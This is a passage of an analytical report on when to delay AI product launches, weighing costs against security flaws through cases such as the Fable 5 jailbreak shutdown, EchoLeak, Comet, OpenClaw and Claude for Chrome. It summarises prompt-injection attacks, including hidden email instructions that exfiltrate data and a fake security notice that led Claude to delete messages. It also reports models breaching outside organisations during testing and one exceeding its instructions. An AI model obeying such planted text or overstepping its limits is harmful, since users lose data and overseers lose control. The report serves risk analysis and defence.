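Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the company says, the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The government restored access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. The 19 days include the negotiations, which had reached an impasse by 16 June, so the engineering may have taken less time.

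The 99% figure applies to a technique that Anthropic already knew. It is weak evidence of how the new filter would hold up against someone who studied it and designed an attack against it, as the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke suggest. Anthropic expects people to find more jailbreaks, and it has opened a reporting programme for them and set up a team to monitor reports around the clock.

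The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. While the model was offline, thezvi predicted something like this in *AI #173*, arguing that a model able to write secure code must be able to recognise insecure code, so no filter could cleanly separate defensive from offensive work. The post's claim that a repair was impossible proved too strong for this technique, but the repair did make the product worse at its main job. Users had already found the first version too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

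Such complaints are hard to avoid because attackers are rare. Suppose a filter redirects 5% of sessions to a weaker model, and one session in 10,000 comes from an attacker. Out of a million sessions, the filter redirects 50,000, of which at most 100 are hostile. At least 499 of every 500 redirected sessions are therefore harmless, and a stricter filter would mostly add more harmless ones.

Nobody has published the total cost of the shutdown. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, who lost access for 19 days. Defenders also lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks or more, which interrupted their search for flaws in their own software. In October, Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported that the company had cited the episode in its share prospectus as the kind of event that could seriously damage its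 reputation. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, dedicated staff and a large allocation of computing power.

Other developers felt the effects too. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners by the time the controls ended.

More testing would not necessarily have prevented the shutdown. Amazon took at most two days to find the bypass in the finished product, so a short private trial might have found it before launch, and Anthropic could then have trained the filter without taking anything away from customers. But Anthropic regarded the behaviour as routine defensive work on the edge of a deliberately wide safety margin, so it might have launched even if its own testers had seen the behaviour in May. An agreement with officials about which findings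 would justify a withdrawal would probably have helped more than another thousand hours of test attacks.

For the company with the email assistant, L, the loss if something goes wrong, should include the loss from a forced withdrawal, even if no attacker ever uses the flaw. Because the company rents its model, it could also lose its product because of a flaw in someone else's. Anthropic's other models stayed available during the shutdown, so a customer that had already tested its product with one of them could have switched that evening. Other customers would have had to choose between an outage and an untested replacement.

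### Assistants and browsers that researchers broke first

The other well-known cases from 2025 involve prompt injection, and in most of them researchers reached the flaw before any known attacker did.

Microsoft 365 Copilot had been on sale for more than a year when the security firm Aim Labs found the EchoLeak flaw. An attacker could email an employee, and when the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot could send company data to the attacker without the employee clicking anything. Aim Labs reported the flaw privately in early 2025 and published it in June, after Microsoft had fixed it on its own servers. Microsoft said no customers were affected. The fix took about five months, during which Copilot stayed on sale and keeping the flaw secret was one of the main protections for customers.

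Perplexity repaired its Comet browser much faster, but the repair was incomplete. It launched Comet in July 2025, and within weeks researchers at Brave showed that text hidden on a web page could lead to the theft of a user's Perplexity account. Perplexity changed the browser within days, but Brave found that the change did not fully fix the flaw. After publishing the flaw in August, Brave reported that Comet was still not fully protected. Brave makes a competing browser, so it had a motive to look for flaws, but its demonstration did not depend on anyone trusting it.

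OpenAI knew about the problem of prompt injection when it launched its ChatGPT Atlas browser in October 2025. Researchers demonstrated such attacks almost immediately, and OpenAI's head of security acknowledged the same week that the problem remained unsolved. OpenAI kept strengthening the browser over the following two months, so its users were in effect taking part in a continuing test.

Google was more explicit about the flaws in Antigravity, a coding tool launched in November 2025. Within days, researchers showed that hidden instructions could make the tool steal passwords and keys from a programmer's computer. Google listed data theft through prompt injection among the product's known issues. Such a list lets careful users keep the tool away from sensitive files, but it doesn't protect other users, who bear a risk they didn't accept. If the email company publishes a similar list, it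 should assume that most customers won't read it and choose the default settings accordingly.

### OpenClaw and Grok

OpenClaw spread quickly in January 2026. It is a free, open-source agent that people install on their own computers and connect to their files, email and messaging accounts. At the end of that month, its developers fixed a flaw that could give an attacker control of the agent if the user clicked a single malicious link. Users remained exposed until they installed the update.

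The greater danger came from OpenClaw's public directory of add-ons. Researchers at Koi Security found more than 300 malicious ones there, many of which installed password-stealing software. These were working attacks on ordinary users, and they appeared within weeks of the product becoming popular. A security review of OpenClaw's own code would have missed them because outsiders wrote them after release. The case supports the warning that a quiet trial with few users reveals little about the danger once a product is famous.

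Grok caused harm on a far larger scale without anyone hacking it. In late December 2025, the social network X made it easy to edit other people's photographs with Grok, the AI model of its sister company xAI. Users quickly began asking for pictures of real women and children in little or no clothing. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, or about 190 a minute, and that some 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

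X restricted the feature to paying users in the second week of January and announced a broader block a few days later. This was faster than the fix for EchoLeak, but most of the damage had already happened, and the images could not be taken back. The victims had not chosen to use the product, so no warning or approval request could have protected them. Apps that undress people in photographs had existed for years, so a reviewer could have predicted the misuse from a one-page description of the feature.

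Repair time matters for prompt injection because an attacker may need weeks to find the flaw and build an attack. When a single plain request is enough for misuse, the hazard rate is close to 100% from the first day, and delay is cheaper than launching unless L is very small. The email company should sort its findings by how much skill an attacker needs before estimating any hazard rates.

### How quickly attackers use published flaws

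Ordinary software provides larger samples. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, studied vulnerabilities that attackers had used and found that the average time between the release of a patch and the first attack fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited vulnerabilities, found that roughly three in ten of those it added to its list in 2025 had been attacked on or before the day they were published.

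These figures cover only flaws that somebody exploited. FIRST, an international association of security teams, estimates that only 2% to 7% of published vulnerabilities have been seen in real attacks. If 5% of flaws were exploited, all within a year, a flaw's average chance of being exploited would be about 0.1% a week, far below the 1.7% at which the email company should prefer to wait.

However, the average is a poor guide to any particular flaw because it includes thousands of vulnerabilities in obscure programs that no criminal would bother with. An assistant that reads customers' email is a more attractive target. The risk is also concentrated soon after publication. If a flaw has a 5% chance of exploitation and half of that risk falls in the first week, the risk that week is 2.5%, which is above the break-even rate even though the weekly average over the year is far below it.

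Before launch, the hidden-email attack hasn't been published, and only the company's testers know about it. But attackers could learn everything they need from a demonstration against a competitor's assistant, so the team should check for similar published attacks before relying on secrecy. Many weaknesses in hosted AI products also never appear in the public vulnerability lists, so the rates for ordinary software may not apply to them.

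### Why cases cannot show how often launches go wrong

People write about Fable 5 and Grok because something happened. When a product ships with an equally serious flaw and no incident follows, there is nothing to report, and its makers have no reason to disclose the flaw. Anyone who studies only the famous cases will therefore overestimate how often serious flaws lead to incidents. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that an outsider claimed a different jailbreak in the week of Fable 5's launch, which Anthropic disputed. Without the government's intervention, Amazon's finding might have attracted as little attention as that claim did.

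The record undercounts attacks because victims never notice some of them. To estimate how often flawed products are attacked, researchers need to know how many of those products were in use and what share of attacks anyone noticed.

Suppose 200 products each ship with a serious flaw that stays open for ten weeks, and the public learns of four exploitations. Over 2,000 product-weeks, that is 0.2% a week, so the email company should launch. But if victims notice only one exploitation in ten, there were actually 40, and the rate is about 2%, so the company should wait. The four news stories are therefore not enough to decide between launching and waiting. Someone who had read only those stories and didn't know about the other 196 products couldn't calculate a rate.

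The AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on press reports, lets a team search for harm caused by products like its own. An hour of reading it might have warned the designers of an image editor that people could use their product to make fake nudes. The US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities is narrower but more useful for urgent decisions, because it lists flaws that attackers are already using.

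None of these collections records how many similar products caused no harm. Their totals also rise when journalists pay more attention or more people use AI, so recorded incidents could double without products becoming more dangerous. The totals also depend on how an incident is defined. Amazon's bypass led to one of the costliest withdrawals of an AI product, but under the OECD's definitions it would probably count as a hazard rather than an incident, because nobody has shown that it harmed anyone.

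A company could learn more from its own launches by recording every serious flaw that was open at release, how long it stayed open and whether the logs show anyone trying to use it. The record would then cover launches without detected attacks as well as those with them. If 20 such flaws were each open for ten weeks without a detected attack, the upper limit on the hazard would be about 1.5% a week by the rule of three. That would be just under the email company's break-even rate, provided that its logs could have detected an attack.

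## What delay costs and what it has bought

Fable 5 was off the market for 19 days because the US government forced Anthropic to act. Most delays are voluntary, so the people who choose one have to justify the cost. The $0.5m a week that the email company has been using as its cost of delay combines several losses, and a team can easily overestimate some and forget others.

### Four kinds of loss

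Most of the revenue that a company misses during a delay arrives later. A customer who planned to subscribe in March subscribes in April and stays just as long, so the company loses only the interest on the money. At 10% a year, receiving $1m four weeks late costs less than $8,000.

A launch delay permanently loses revenue when customers sign with a rival or when sales end on a fixed date. If a company will replace its assistant a year after the planned launch, even if the launch slips, a four-week delay removes four of the 52 weeks of sales, or about 8%. A tax-filing assistant that misses the filing deadline loses almost a whole year's sales.

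| Part of the cost | What to count | What to leave out | Invented figure per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Sales that will never happen | Sales that will happen later | $0.2m |
| Ground lost to rivals | Future customers who will follow the first ones to a competitor | Customers already counted as lost sales | $0.15m |
| Staff and computing | Other work the team could have done, and computers standing idle | Salaries the company would pay anyway | $0.15m |
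| Users left with an older product | The time, money or safety they lose | Benefits they can get from another product | $1m, borne by users |

The first three rows add up to the company's $0.5m. A sales department might give a much larger number by counting every missed sale. If the assistant would bring in $2m a week and the company counted all of that as its cost of delay, the break-even hazard would rise from 1.7% to 6.7% a week, and the company would launch with flaws it ought to fix first.

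Delaying a launch can cost users safety as well as convenience. On Anthropic's hidden-instruction benchmark, Claude Opus 5 resisted repeated attacks much better than Opus 4.8. If Anthropic had held back Opus 5 to fix a smaller weakness, its customers would have kept using the more vulnerable model during the delay.

### Leads that last seven weeks

Delay does the most harm when a product's advantage will expire on a date its maker can't control. Developers of the most advanced models are in this position. The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into an index of model capability, and OpenAI's GPT-4 led that index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median lead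 lasted about seven weeks.

Suppose a model is ready today and a rival will overtake it in seven weeks. A six-week delay would cut the time its maker could advertise the best model available from seven weeks to one, a loss of about 86%. The same delay would remove only about 6% of a two-year sales period.

But a company can lead for longer than the seven weeks that a single model does. On the index, OpenAI overtook its own GPT-5.4 Pro with GPT-5.5 Pro seven weeks after releasing the earlier model. The gains from one model to the next are also small. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026 and Opus 4.8 six weeks later, and they scored 156.3 and 158.3. Epoch AI's margins of error for the two models overlap almost completely, so many customers might not notice the wait.

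Developers can delay longer without losing their lead when their rivals are further behind. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. The best models with openly released weights have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026, according to another Epoch AI analysis. A six-week delay would use up about a fifth of a seven-month lead.

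The email company rents its model, so it doesn't compete for first place on this index. If its model supplier keeps pace with the leaders, a delay of two or three months might let it launch with a better model than it had planned to use, but it would have to repeat its security tests on that model. Its deadline depends on other things, such as when a large customer will choose a vendor.

### What investors think a delay costs

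Share prices offer a way to estimate these losses without relying on the company's own figures. An event study measures how far a company's shares moved on the day of some news, after subtracting the movement that the rest of the market would explain:

Abnormal return = R − (α + β × M)

Here R is the share's return that day and M is the market's. Researchers use earlier trading to estimate α, the share's usual drift, and β, how strongly the share follows the market. If a share with a β of 1.5 and no drift falls 4% on a day when the market falls 1%, the abnormal return is −2.5%. Researchers then average the abnormal returns over many companies, so that unrelated news tends to cancel out.

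*Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm* (Kevin Hendricks and Vinod Singhal, 1997) applied this method to companies that had announced a late product. Rahul Telang and Sunil Wattal used it in 2007 to study software makers when someone disclosed a flaw in their products. In 2021, Shinichi Kamiya, Jun-Koo Kang and colleagues reported on companies that attackers had hacked.

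| Study | Events | Average effect on share price | An important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendricks and Singhal | 101 announced delays | A fall of 5.25% | Investors may be reacting to whatever caused the delay |
| Telang and Wattal | 147 disclosed flaws | A fall of about 0.6% | Customers bear much of the damage, and share prices ignore it |
| Kamiya and colleagues | Successful cyberattacks on listed companies | A clear fall only when attackers took customers' financial information | Nobody can study attacks that stayed secret |

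The loss after announcing a delay is about nine times the loss after a flaw is disclosed, but that doesn't mean a company should always ship. A delay is often a sign to investors that the engineering is going badly or that the product doesn't work, and those problems would hurt the company even if it launched on time. Software flaws are so common that investors expect some, and the share price may already reflect them. Most disclosed flaws also never lead to an attack, so the 0.6% loss reflects embarrassment more than the damage a disaster would do.

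The percentages also apply to companies of different sizes. A 0.6% fall at a company worth $100 billion is a loss of $600 million, while a 5.25% fall at a company worth $1 billion is a loss of about $53 million.

Telang and Wattal also found that share prices fell further when the flaw was severe and when the company had no patch ready at the time of disclosure. Small companies and those in competitive markets lost more too. An email start-up with no repair for prompt injection fits all of these descriptions, so it should expect a larger loss than average.

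Even a reliable average effect doesn't establish the effect in a single case. If a share's abnormal return typically varies by 3% from day to day, averaging over 147 events reduces that noise to about 0.25%, so researchers can detect an effect of 0.6%. The same effect in one company on one day would be too small to distinguish from the noise.

### What five delays changed

| Product | Length of the delay | Reason | What the company did |
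|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Up to about a week | It might have helped people make biological weapons | Tested it and found less danger than feared |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | About three weeks | Nobody can recall released weights | Ran more safety tests |
| Microsoft Recall, June 2024 | About ten months | Malicious programs could read a record of the user's screen | Redesigned how the feature stores and unlocks its data |
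| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Two weeks of paused training | It might have had critical hacking abilities | Tightened internal controls and restricted the strongest features |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | No new date reported | It did not reliably stay within its instructions | Shelved the planned October release |

Anthropic's delay to Claude 3.7 Sonnet was short but came at an awkward time. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), relaying a Bloomberg report, says that Anthropic's safety staff warned Dario Amodei about biological weapons when the model was nearly ready. Amodei was then closing an investment round valuing the company at more than $61 billion, and he called the decision to delay painful. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it.

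In hindsight, that week's delay had no benefit, but Anthropic could not have known that beforehand. If the tests had gone the other way, the company's rules would have required stronger safeguards, a deliberately weakened model or a longer delay. A week is a short time to wait for results that could change the decision.

OpenAI also used its delay mainly to gather evidence. It had already moved the release of its open-weight model from June to later in the summer for reasons unrelated to safety. On 11 July 2025, days before the new date, its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release again because OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were out. Its researchers trained versions of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and judged that even these fell short of OpenAI's "High" danger level. The company released the model on 5 August.

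The delay probably did little harm to OpenAI's competitive position. On 25 July the Chinese company Alibaba released an open-weight model that scores higher on Epoch AI's index than the larger of OpenAI's two versions (145.0 against 140.6). A mid-July launch would have given OpenAI at most about ten days before that release. It is harder to say what the extra tests prevented, since they revealed no reason to withhold the model.

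Recall is the clearest example of a delay that led to a better design. Microsoft had planned to ship Recall, a searchable record of the user's screen, with a new line of laptops on 18 June 2024. Security researchers who tried it before launch found that it stored text from its screenshots in an unencrypted database, which malware running under the user's account could copy. Days before the launch, Microsoft decided to sell the laptops without Recall.

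The company then promised a trial version for October, moved it to December and delivered it in late November. The general release followed on 25 April 2025. In the new version, Recall encrypts the images, stays off until the user turns it on and requires proof of identity before showing anything. A fix after launch would have come too late for anyone whose history a thief had already copied. However, the delay lasted about ten months, much longer than the few weeks someone might have estimated in June 2024.

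The redesign made Recall's stored data much harder to steal, but the feature still collected information that users would not want it to keep. In May 2025 the messaging app Signal began blocking Recall from capturing its chats on Windows. In August *The Register* found that Recall still saved some passwords and card details despite its filter for sensitive information.

OpenAI's pause in August 2026 was shorter and affected the company's internal work before it affected customers. On 7 August OpenAI said that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in GPT-6 Astra, and it paused any internal work with the model that did not meet stricter controls. *Path to Astra* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in the training that prepares OpenAI's models for release, and a hold on its largest planned training run until 28 August. The launch began on 3 September, with a public version that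 refuses advanced hacking requests. The pause probably delayed the launch by less than four weeks.

Later that month OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it had to balance the model's abilities against unauthorised behaviour. A restriction like the one on GPT-6 Astra would probably not have solved this problem. A filter can block requests for help with hacking, but it does much less when the user asks for something harmless and the model goes further than its instructions allow.

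### What Anthropic postponed in November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a delay, and news reports differed on what it had delayed. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a six-week delay to a model's public release. The Associated Press report on WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, describes a delay to pretraining, the first stage of building a model. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January.

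Anthropic announced a training delay and a release delay, but the six weeks apply only to training. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the company delayed pretraining "by at least six weeks, from November to January", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. In a separate passage, quoted by Johnson, he writes that the company recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests. He doesn't say how long that pause would last. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* and Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* also report two separate decisions.

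Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. It will try waiting 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to help develop more capable ones.

Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the training delay. Anthropic is using the time to protect its model weights from theft and to make its models follow human intentions more reliably. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 employees to this work, in addition to the dozens already moved, and has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. The delay therefore takes those employees away from whatever they would have built instead, although smaller research projects will continue, according to Business Today.

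Anthropic also reports finding and fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This figure measures effort, and outsiders can't tell from it how many serious issues remain or how many of the repairs needed a delay. A better measure would be whether skilled testers who failed to steal the weights in January could have stolen them in November.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the delay, since the company set both the original date and the new one. The newsletter also points out that Anthropic's share prospectus had already disclosed a pretraining delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. It concedes that this disclosure makes the delay more credible, because a company can face legal action over a false statement in a prospectus. The disclosure also makes the November announcement less new than the headlines suggested. Outside evaluators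 might be able to confirm the dates, since they now have employee-like access at Anthropic, according to Johnson.

The delay has probably cost Anthropic little revenue so far. The company released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so it had recent products to sell, and any loss from late pretraining will come when the next generation arrives later than it would have. The hold on general releases could cost more in the short term, depending on how long it lasts. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic lost more earlier in the year, when it held back Mythos from February to June. Amodei later wrote that this had probably used up a significant part of a lead of several months.

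### The share price that day

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement and closed at $106.45. For a company worth about $1.3 trillion, that is a gain of roughly $200 billion. The day's trading can't support the conclusion that investors reward caution.

Anthropic's shares were already rising. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reports that they gained about 11% in the previous session and another 3% before trading opened that day. MSCI was about to add Anthropic to some of its widely used share indexes, and funds that copy those indexes had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the essay.

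The price was also moving a lot for other reasons. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November at $83. *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026) records a low of $73.85 on 25 November and a close of $121.04 on 3 December, a rise of 64% in just over a week. Investors were still working out how to value a company so new to the stock market, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026). An event study needs a long run of ordinary trading to estimate how a share normally behaves, and Anthropic had only six earlier trading days. At most, the rise is evidence that investors did not see the delay as a disaster.

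### Harm during the wait

The extra testing during a delay can cause harm. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations' systems during testing. KTVU reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its models had breached three organisations. Google's cases happened in May, but the company disclosed them only in September, after a newspaper asked about them.

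Three breached organisations in 141,000 runs is one for every 47,000 runs. If a delay added 10,000 similar runs a week, the developer could expect to breach about one outside organisation every five weeks. The rate for any given test could be far higher or lower, because most tests pose no threat to outsiders and nearly all the risk comes from tests in which a model practises hacking or can reach the internet.

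These accidents add to the cost of waiting. If each extra week of testing had a 2% chance of causing a $5m accident, the email company should add $0.1m to its weekly cost of delay. It should count only the risk from tests that the delay makes necessary, since it would run many of the others after launch anyway.

The email company can avoid most of this risk. Its testers don't need a model to attack anyone, and they can fill their test accounts with invented messages. They should also make sure the test assistant can't send anything to a real outside address. Testing the leak on a copy of an employee's real inbox could cause the loss that the delay was meant to prevent.

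For developers of the most capable models, a delay can reduce the danger if it covers risky training and tests as well as the release. OpenAI's August pause did this in part. But a developer that stops testing also stops learning about its model, so it needs to improve containment during the pause and then resume testing.

A withheld product can also attract thieves. Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos, a model Anthropic had called too dangerous for the public, on the day the company announced it. A delay protects people only from attackers who have no other way to get access before the public release.

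### The incident that did not happen

A company can measure what it lost by delaying a launch, but it can't observe the incidents the delay prevented. Microsoft spent months rebuilding Recall, and nobody knows how many people would have had their screen histories stolen if the first version had shipped. Thieves might have exploited the database within days or ignored it for a year.

A first year without a serious incident can't show whether delaying a launch to repair a flaw was necessary or a waste. Suppose the repair lowers the chance of a serious incident in that year from 6% to 2%. A year without one is then almost as likely without the repair (94%) as with it (98%). To detect the difference reliably, researchers would need to follow roughly 370 launches with the repair and another 370 without it, using products that are similar in other respects. No such collection exists.

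This gap makes the next delay harder to argue for. A manager who delayed and then had a year without incidents will hear that the danger was exaggerated. One who shipped with the flaw will probably have no incidents that year either, and may conclude that the testers worry too much.

The email company can recover part of the missing evidence by keeping a copy of the unrepaired assistant in a sealed test environment. Whenever engineers find a hostile email to the launched product in the logs, they can run it against both versions. If the attack works only on the old version, that is direct evidence that the repair stopped it. The comparison will still miss some attacks, because criminals might have tried different ones against the weaker version.

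## Launching to some users or with some features held back

The company with the email assistant could launch partially instead of waiting or launching to everyone. Launching an assistant that cannot send files would cost an expected $0.29m a week, compared with $0.5m for waiting and $0.9m for a full launch. Other partial launches limit who gets the product, and they stop different attackers.

### Four ways to hold something back

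| Form | What it limits | What stays open in the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Invited testers | How many people are at risk, and how sensitive their data is | Every tester's mailbox |
| Percentage rollout | How many people are at risk | The mailboxes of whoever is in the sample, which may include a bank or a hospital |
| Risky feature switched off | What a successful attack can do | Harm through the remaining features |
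| Restricted version for the public, fuller one for vetted users | Who can use a dangerous ability | Attacks by outsiders on the vetted users |

The last form suits products whose users may be attackers, such as an AI model that can write exploits. OpenAI used it for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic used it for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It does little against the hidden email, because that attack comes from a stranger and targets the customer. Inviting testers helps more, since the company can pick people with nothing valuable in their inboxes.

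### What a 1% rollout leaves untouched

Suppose the company expects a million users and starts with 10,000, chosen at random. A criminal sends the hostile email to a huge list of addresses that includes all the expected users, and the attack works on 0.2% of those who have the product. This would cause about 2,000 leaks after a full launch but about 20 during the rollout, because harm that spreads evenly over users falls in proportion to their number.

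Suppose an attacker wants the files of one law firm, where 200 people would use the assistant and any of them can open the shared files. The attacker needs only one of the 200 to be in the rollout. If the company admits 1% of individual users at random, the chance of that is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%, so the limited rollout does little to protect this firm. If the company admitted 1% of whole organisations instead, the chance would fall to 1%.

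It is also hard to keep out an attacker who only needs their own account and doesn't need to target other users. If a rollout admits a random 1% of accounts, someone who registers 300 accounts has a 95% chance of getting at least one admitted.

A small rollout also does little to reduce the cost of delay, because 99% of customers are still waiting. If that cost falls in proportion, the company still loses $0.495m a week. Adding 1% of the expected harm brings the total to $0.504m, slightly more than waiting. If half of the expected harm came from a determined attacker like the one above, the total would be about $0.89m, almost as much as a full launch. The company should therefore choose a 1% rollout for what it can learn.

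### Claude for Chrome, from 1,000 users to general release

Anthropic widened access in stages to a browser extension that lets its Claude model read pages, click links and fill in forms. In August 2025 it opened the extension to 1,000 subscribers on its Max plan. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Anthropic asked for volunteers whose work is not sensitive. The company blocked some types of websites, including financial services, and Claude asked for approval before high-risk actions such as purchases.

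Before the pilot, Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, with Claude acting on its own. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without mitigations and 11.2% with them. In one case, an email posing as a security notice got Claude to delete the user's messages. The mitigations stopped this attack. In a separate test of four browser-specific attack types, they cut the success rate from 35.7% to zero.

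Simon Willison (2025), the developer whose online exchange supplied David C's rule about privileges, called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate". He struggled to imagine when releasing such a tool without complete protection would be a good idea. His criticism applies most strongly to the autonomous mode that Anthropic had tested, which he noted the company did not recommend using.

| Date | Who could use the extension | Attack success with safeguards | Test |
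|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | 11.2% | 123 cases in 29 scenarios |
| November 2025 | All Max subscribers | 1.4% with Claude Opus 4.5 | Adaptive attacker with 100 tries per environment |
| August 2026 | All paid plans | 0% to 0.3% with newer models | Stronger attacks by professional red teamers |

The tests differ, so the last two columns do not show a single trend. But security did improve by November. On the November test, the older Claude Sonnet 4 with the old safeguards let through 10.7% of attacks. Anthropic still regarded a 1% success rate as a "meaningful risk". Engadget's *Claude Cowork can now run in a Chrome sidebar* reports that the extension reached all of the company's users in late 2025.

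Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes the last step, in which Claude began to act without asking the user to approve each action. A separate classifier checked each action first. The company retired the test it had used in the pilot because none of the test's attacks succeeded against the newer models, even without the added safeguards.

Anthropic also tried Opus 4.5, with the strongest safeguards available in November 2025, on the harder test that replaced this one. Attacks succeeded 16.7% of the time, barely less than the 17.6% with no safeguards. A very similar setup had scored 1.4% when Anthropic widened access, so the success rate was about 12 times higher against better attacks. @IT's *Claudeがブラウザを自律操作する「Claude in Chrome」一般提供 プロンプトインジェクションをどう防ぐ？* (2026) reports that red teamers developed those attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, which came out the following April,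 so users in November may never have faced anything as strong. Even so, a team that widens access because the attack success rate has fallen should first check whether the test is still hard enough.

### Mythos Preview and a head start for defenders

Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that can find and exploit software flaws, could endanger people who have never used it, whereas a flaw in the Chrome extension mainly endangers the extension's users. Anthropic therefore gave the model to defenders first.

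Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the programme on 7 April, with no plan to release the model generally. Eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, could use the model to search for flaws in their own software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software had the same access. Anthropic offered up to $100m in free use.

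Mozilla used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to find 271 security flaws in its Firefox browser, and fixed them in Firefox 150. An earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148, according to Mozilla's announcement, which Schneier quotes in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase to both the new model and much better methods for directing AI models and filtering out their false reports.

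Mozilla rated 180 of the flaws high, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating does not mean an attacker could have taken over the browser, since that usually requires combining several flaws, and Mozilla did not generally build exploits to check. More than 100 people contributed code to the repairs, and Firefox shipped 423 security fixes in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

Few projects could keep up like that. On 22 May an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high or critical flaws. Anthropic had also reported 530 such flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Across all severities, they had patched 97 of 1,596, according to a company dashboard quoted in Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). Many of the reports were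 only weeks old, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not write patches fast enough.

The security firm VulnCheck questioned whether the flaws were as severe as Claude had rated them. Anthropic's own figures partly support that doubt. Reviewers, mostly from independent firms, checked 1,752 reported flaws in open-source software that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. About 91% were real, but only 62% deserved the rating.

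A head start protects people only when defenders use it to install patches. If defenders find many flaws but don't fix them, attackers can rediscover those flaws once they have a similar model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a later response to this problem, $35m in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers secure their software.

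The programme grew by about 150 organisations in June, and each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a general release would need "highly robust safeguards" that, to the company's knowledge, no developer had yet built. A week later Anthropic launched Fable 5 to the public with its filters. The post had set no measurable standard, so outsiders could not use it to judge whether the filters were good enough.

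Giving defenders priority also means choosing which defenders get access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A company outside the programme has to defend itself with weaker tools, even if it has good reasons to want the stronger one. By October, Anthropic had set up three levels of access that security professionals could apply for.

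### How long should the head start last?

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) treats this question as a 48-round game between a laboratory, a defender and an attacker. The laboratory moves first and chooses W, the number of rounds during which only the defender has the laboratory's new AI model. If W is zero, the defender and the attacker get the model at the same time. The laboratory can also withhold it from both for the whole game. The defender and the attacker then race over one to three software flaws.

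In each round, each side can attempt one step on one flaw. The defender must find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, after which users take nine rounds to install it. The attacker needs only to find the flaw and build an exploit, or can work backwards from a patch that the defender has shipped. Each side's AI model determines its chance of completing a step. Once the exploit works, the attacker can use it every round, and the damage falls as more users install the patch:

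Damage per round = d × (1 − share of users with the patch)

Here d is the damage when nobody has the patch. The laboratory chooses W to maximise its own payoff:

U = defender's welfare − c × rounds withheld from the attacker

The defender's welfare is negative and consists of the expected damage and a small penalty for each step the defender takes. The laboratory loses c for every round it holds the AI model back from general release.

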